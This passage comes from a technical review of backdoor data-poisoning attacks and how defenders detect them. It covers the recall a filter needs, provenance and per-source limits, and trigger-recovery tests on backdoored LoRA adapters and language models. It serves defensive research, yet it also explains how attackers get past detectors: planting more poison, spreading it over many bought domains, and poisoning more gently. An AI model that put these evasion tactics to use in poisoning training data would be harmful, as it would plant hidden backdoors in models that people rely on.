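| Confusion training | 100% | 0 | 1.6% |

Fourteen poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough for the attack to succeed a third of the time. The frequency search left two more images than spectral signatures, but attack success was more than four times as high. Perhaps the images the frequency search missed were more effective, or success rises steeply at about that number of remaining images. On the traffic signs, activation clustering found 95.6% of the Blend poison, but the attack still succeeded 71.8% of the time, so reporting only recall would have made the defence look strong.

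A useful control is to remove the same number of samples at random, since training on less data can change a model by itself. When Li and colleagues did this for BadCLIP++, attack success stayed above 87%, compared with 4.2% when TraceGuard selected the samples to remove. The tester should also report accuracy on clean inputs, because a filter that deletes much of the dataset can stop an attack by damaging the model.

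### How much recall is enough

If an attacker plants m samples and the detector has recall r, then (1 − r)m samples survive. Suppose the attack works with k samples but not with fewer. The owner needs (1 − r)m < k, so

r > 1 − k/m.

In the pretraining experiments described earlier, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The minimum lies between the two, so the table gives the required recall for both values of k.

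| Documents planted | Recall must exceed, if k = 250 | Recall must exceed, if k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 98% |
| 25,000 | 99% | 99.6% |

An attacker can thus defeat a detector with a fixed recall by planting more poisoned samples. In the two-stage example, the 72 surviving samples would be harmless if the attack needed 100. If it needed only 50, the second check would have made inspection easier but left a working backdoor in the data.

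The speech experiments are consistent with the rule, although at a much higher poison rate. In the main test, 5,407 recordings were poisoned, or 6.3% of the dataset. Thebaud and colleagues found that a few dozen were enough for the attack to work, so a filter needed about 99% recall to stop it. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poison, leaving about 1,600 recordings, and attack success stayed at 99.5%. The researchers' own filter removed 99.7%, leaving about 15, and success fell to 0.25%.

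The rule uses a fixed k, but attack success usually rises gradually. In the adapter experiments, it climbed from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 92% with 23, so k depends on the success rate the owner can tolerate. The same experiments showed that k also varies with the model, and Souly and colleagues found that it varies with how densely the poison fills each batch. An owner who calculates k for one training setup and then changes the setup may get the wrong answer from the rule.

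It also assumes that the surviving poisoned samples are as effective as the average one. A detector may miss the samples that contribute most to the attack. This may have happened when TraceGuard removed 91% of the ToxicTextCLIP poison and attack success did not change. A tester can check by removing the same number of poisoned samples at random and comparing the retrained models.

The rule fails altogether for attacks that depend on the share of poison, such as the one by Draganov and colleagues that changes a model's attitude to a subject. To stop these attacks, the owner has to bring the poisoned share of the remaining data below some limit. Every clean sample that the filter removes raises that share and makes the limit harder to meet.

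A defender doesn't know m or k for a real attack, so the rule is most useful for ruling out detectors. A detector with 80% recall in tests offers no protection against an attacker who can plant five times as many poisoned samples as the attack needs.

### When no detector passes

An owner without an adequate detector can still record where each sample came from. These records make weak flags more useful because poisoned samples tend to be concentrated in particular sources. Suppose the 500 poisoned samples in the two-stage example came from five sources that each supplied 1,000 samples. After both checks, each of these sources would have about 86 flagged samples, while an honest source of the same size would usually have none. The owner could then remove everything from the five sources, including the poisoned samples that the checks missed.

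An attacker can avoid this by spreading the poison over many sources, and a limit on how much each source can contribute forces them to do so. If the attack needs k samples and the limit is c per source, the attacker has to control at least k/c sources. With k = 250 and a limit of ten documents per website, that is 25 websites. The limit makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, since one person can buy many expired domains. It also discards good data from large honest sources, so an owner might apply it only to unvetted sources.

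The owner can also test the trained model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the tester put 21 possible trigger phrases in front of known injections and checked whether any phrase made the adapter call the injections benign. This separated all 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, even when the list omitted the exact trigger, as long as it included references to other RFCs. With no RFC phrases on the list, one version of the test caught 25 of the 30 and raised no false alarms. The five adapters it missed were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, where the backdoor worked only some of the time. Because there were only four clean adapters, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate extends to 49%.

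A related test used only the adapter's weights and measured how uneven the updates were in size. It separated the same 34 adapters perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 on the larger model. An owner who relies on such a test has to recalibrate it for each base model.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to recover triggers from about 800 backdoored language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The simplest method, which worked best, tested about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three gradient-based search methods never found it.

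A real defender should expect a worse result, because the experimenters put the trigger on the list and tested it in the position used in training. A list of single tokens can also miss a trigger that is a phrase. A high success rate doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. On one model, 97% of the random tokens changed the answer, so the trigger's ranking first was not evidence of a backdoor.

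ToxScreen includes models with poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but none below 1%. Most have a rate of 10%, and Hughes and colleagues don't report results separately for each rate, so their results don't show whether triggers become harder to recover as poison gets rarer.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in a text classifier using either 3% poison or a gentler setup with 0.5% poison and half the learning rate. They stopped training in both setups once the attack succeeded 70% of the time. Across two datasets, three triggers and three detectors of backdoored models, the gentler setup made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one case they examined closely, the model's loss on the true trigger was about 5.0 with the gentler setup and 0.6 with the 3% setup, so a detector could reach the trigger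 in its search and still fail to identify it. Because the poison rate and the learning rate changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from rarer poison.
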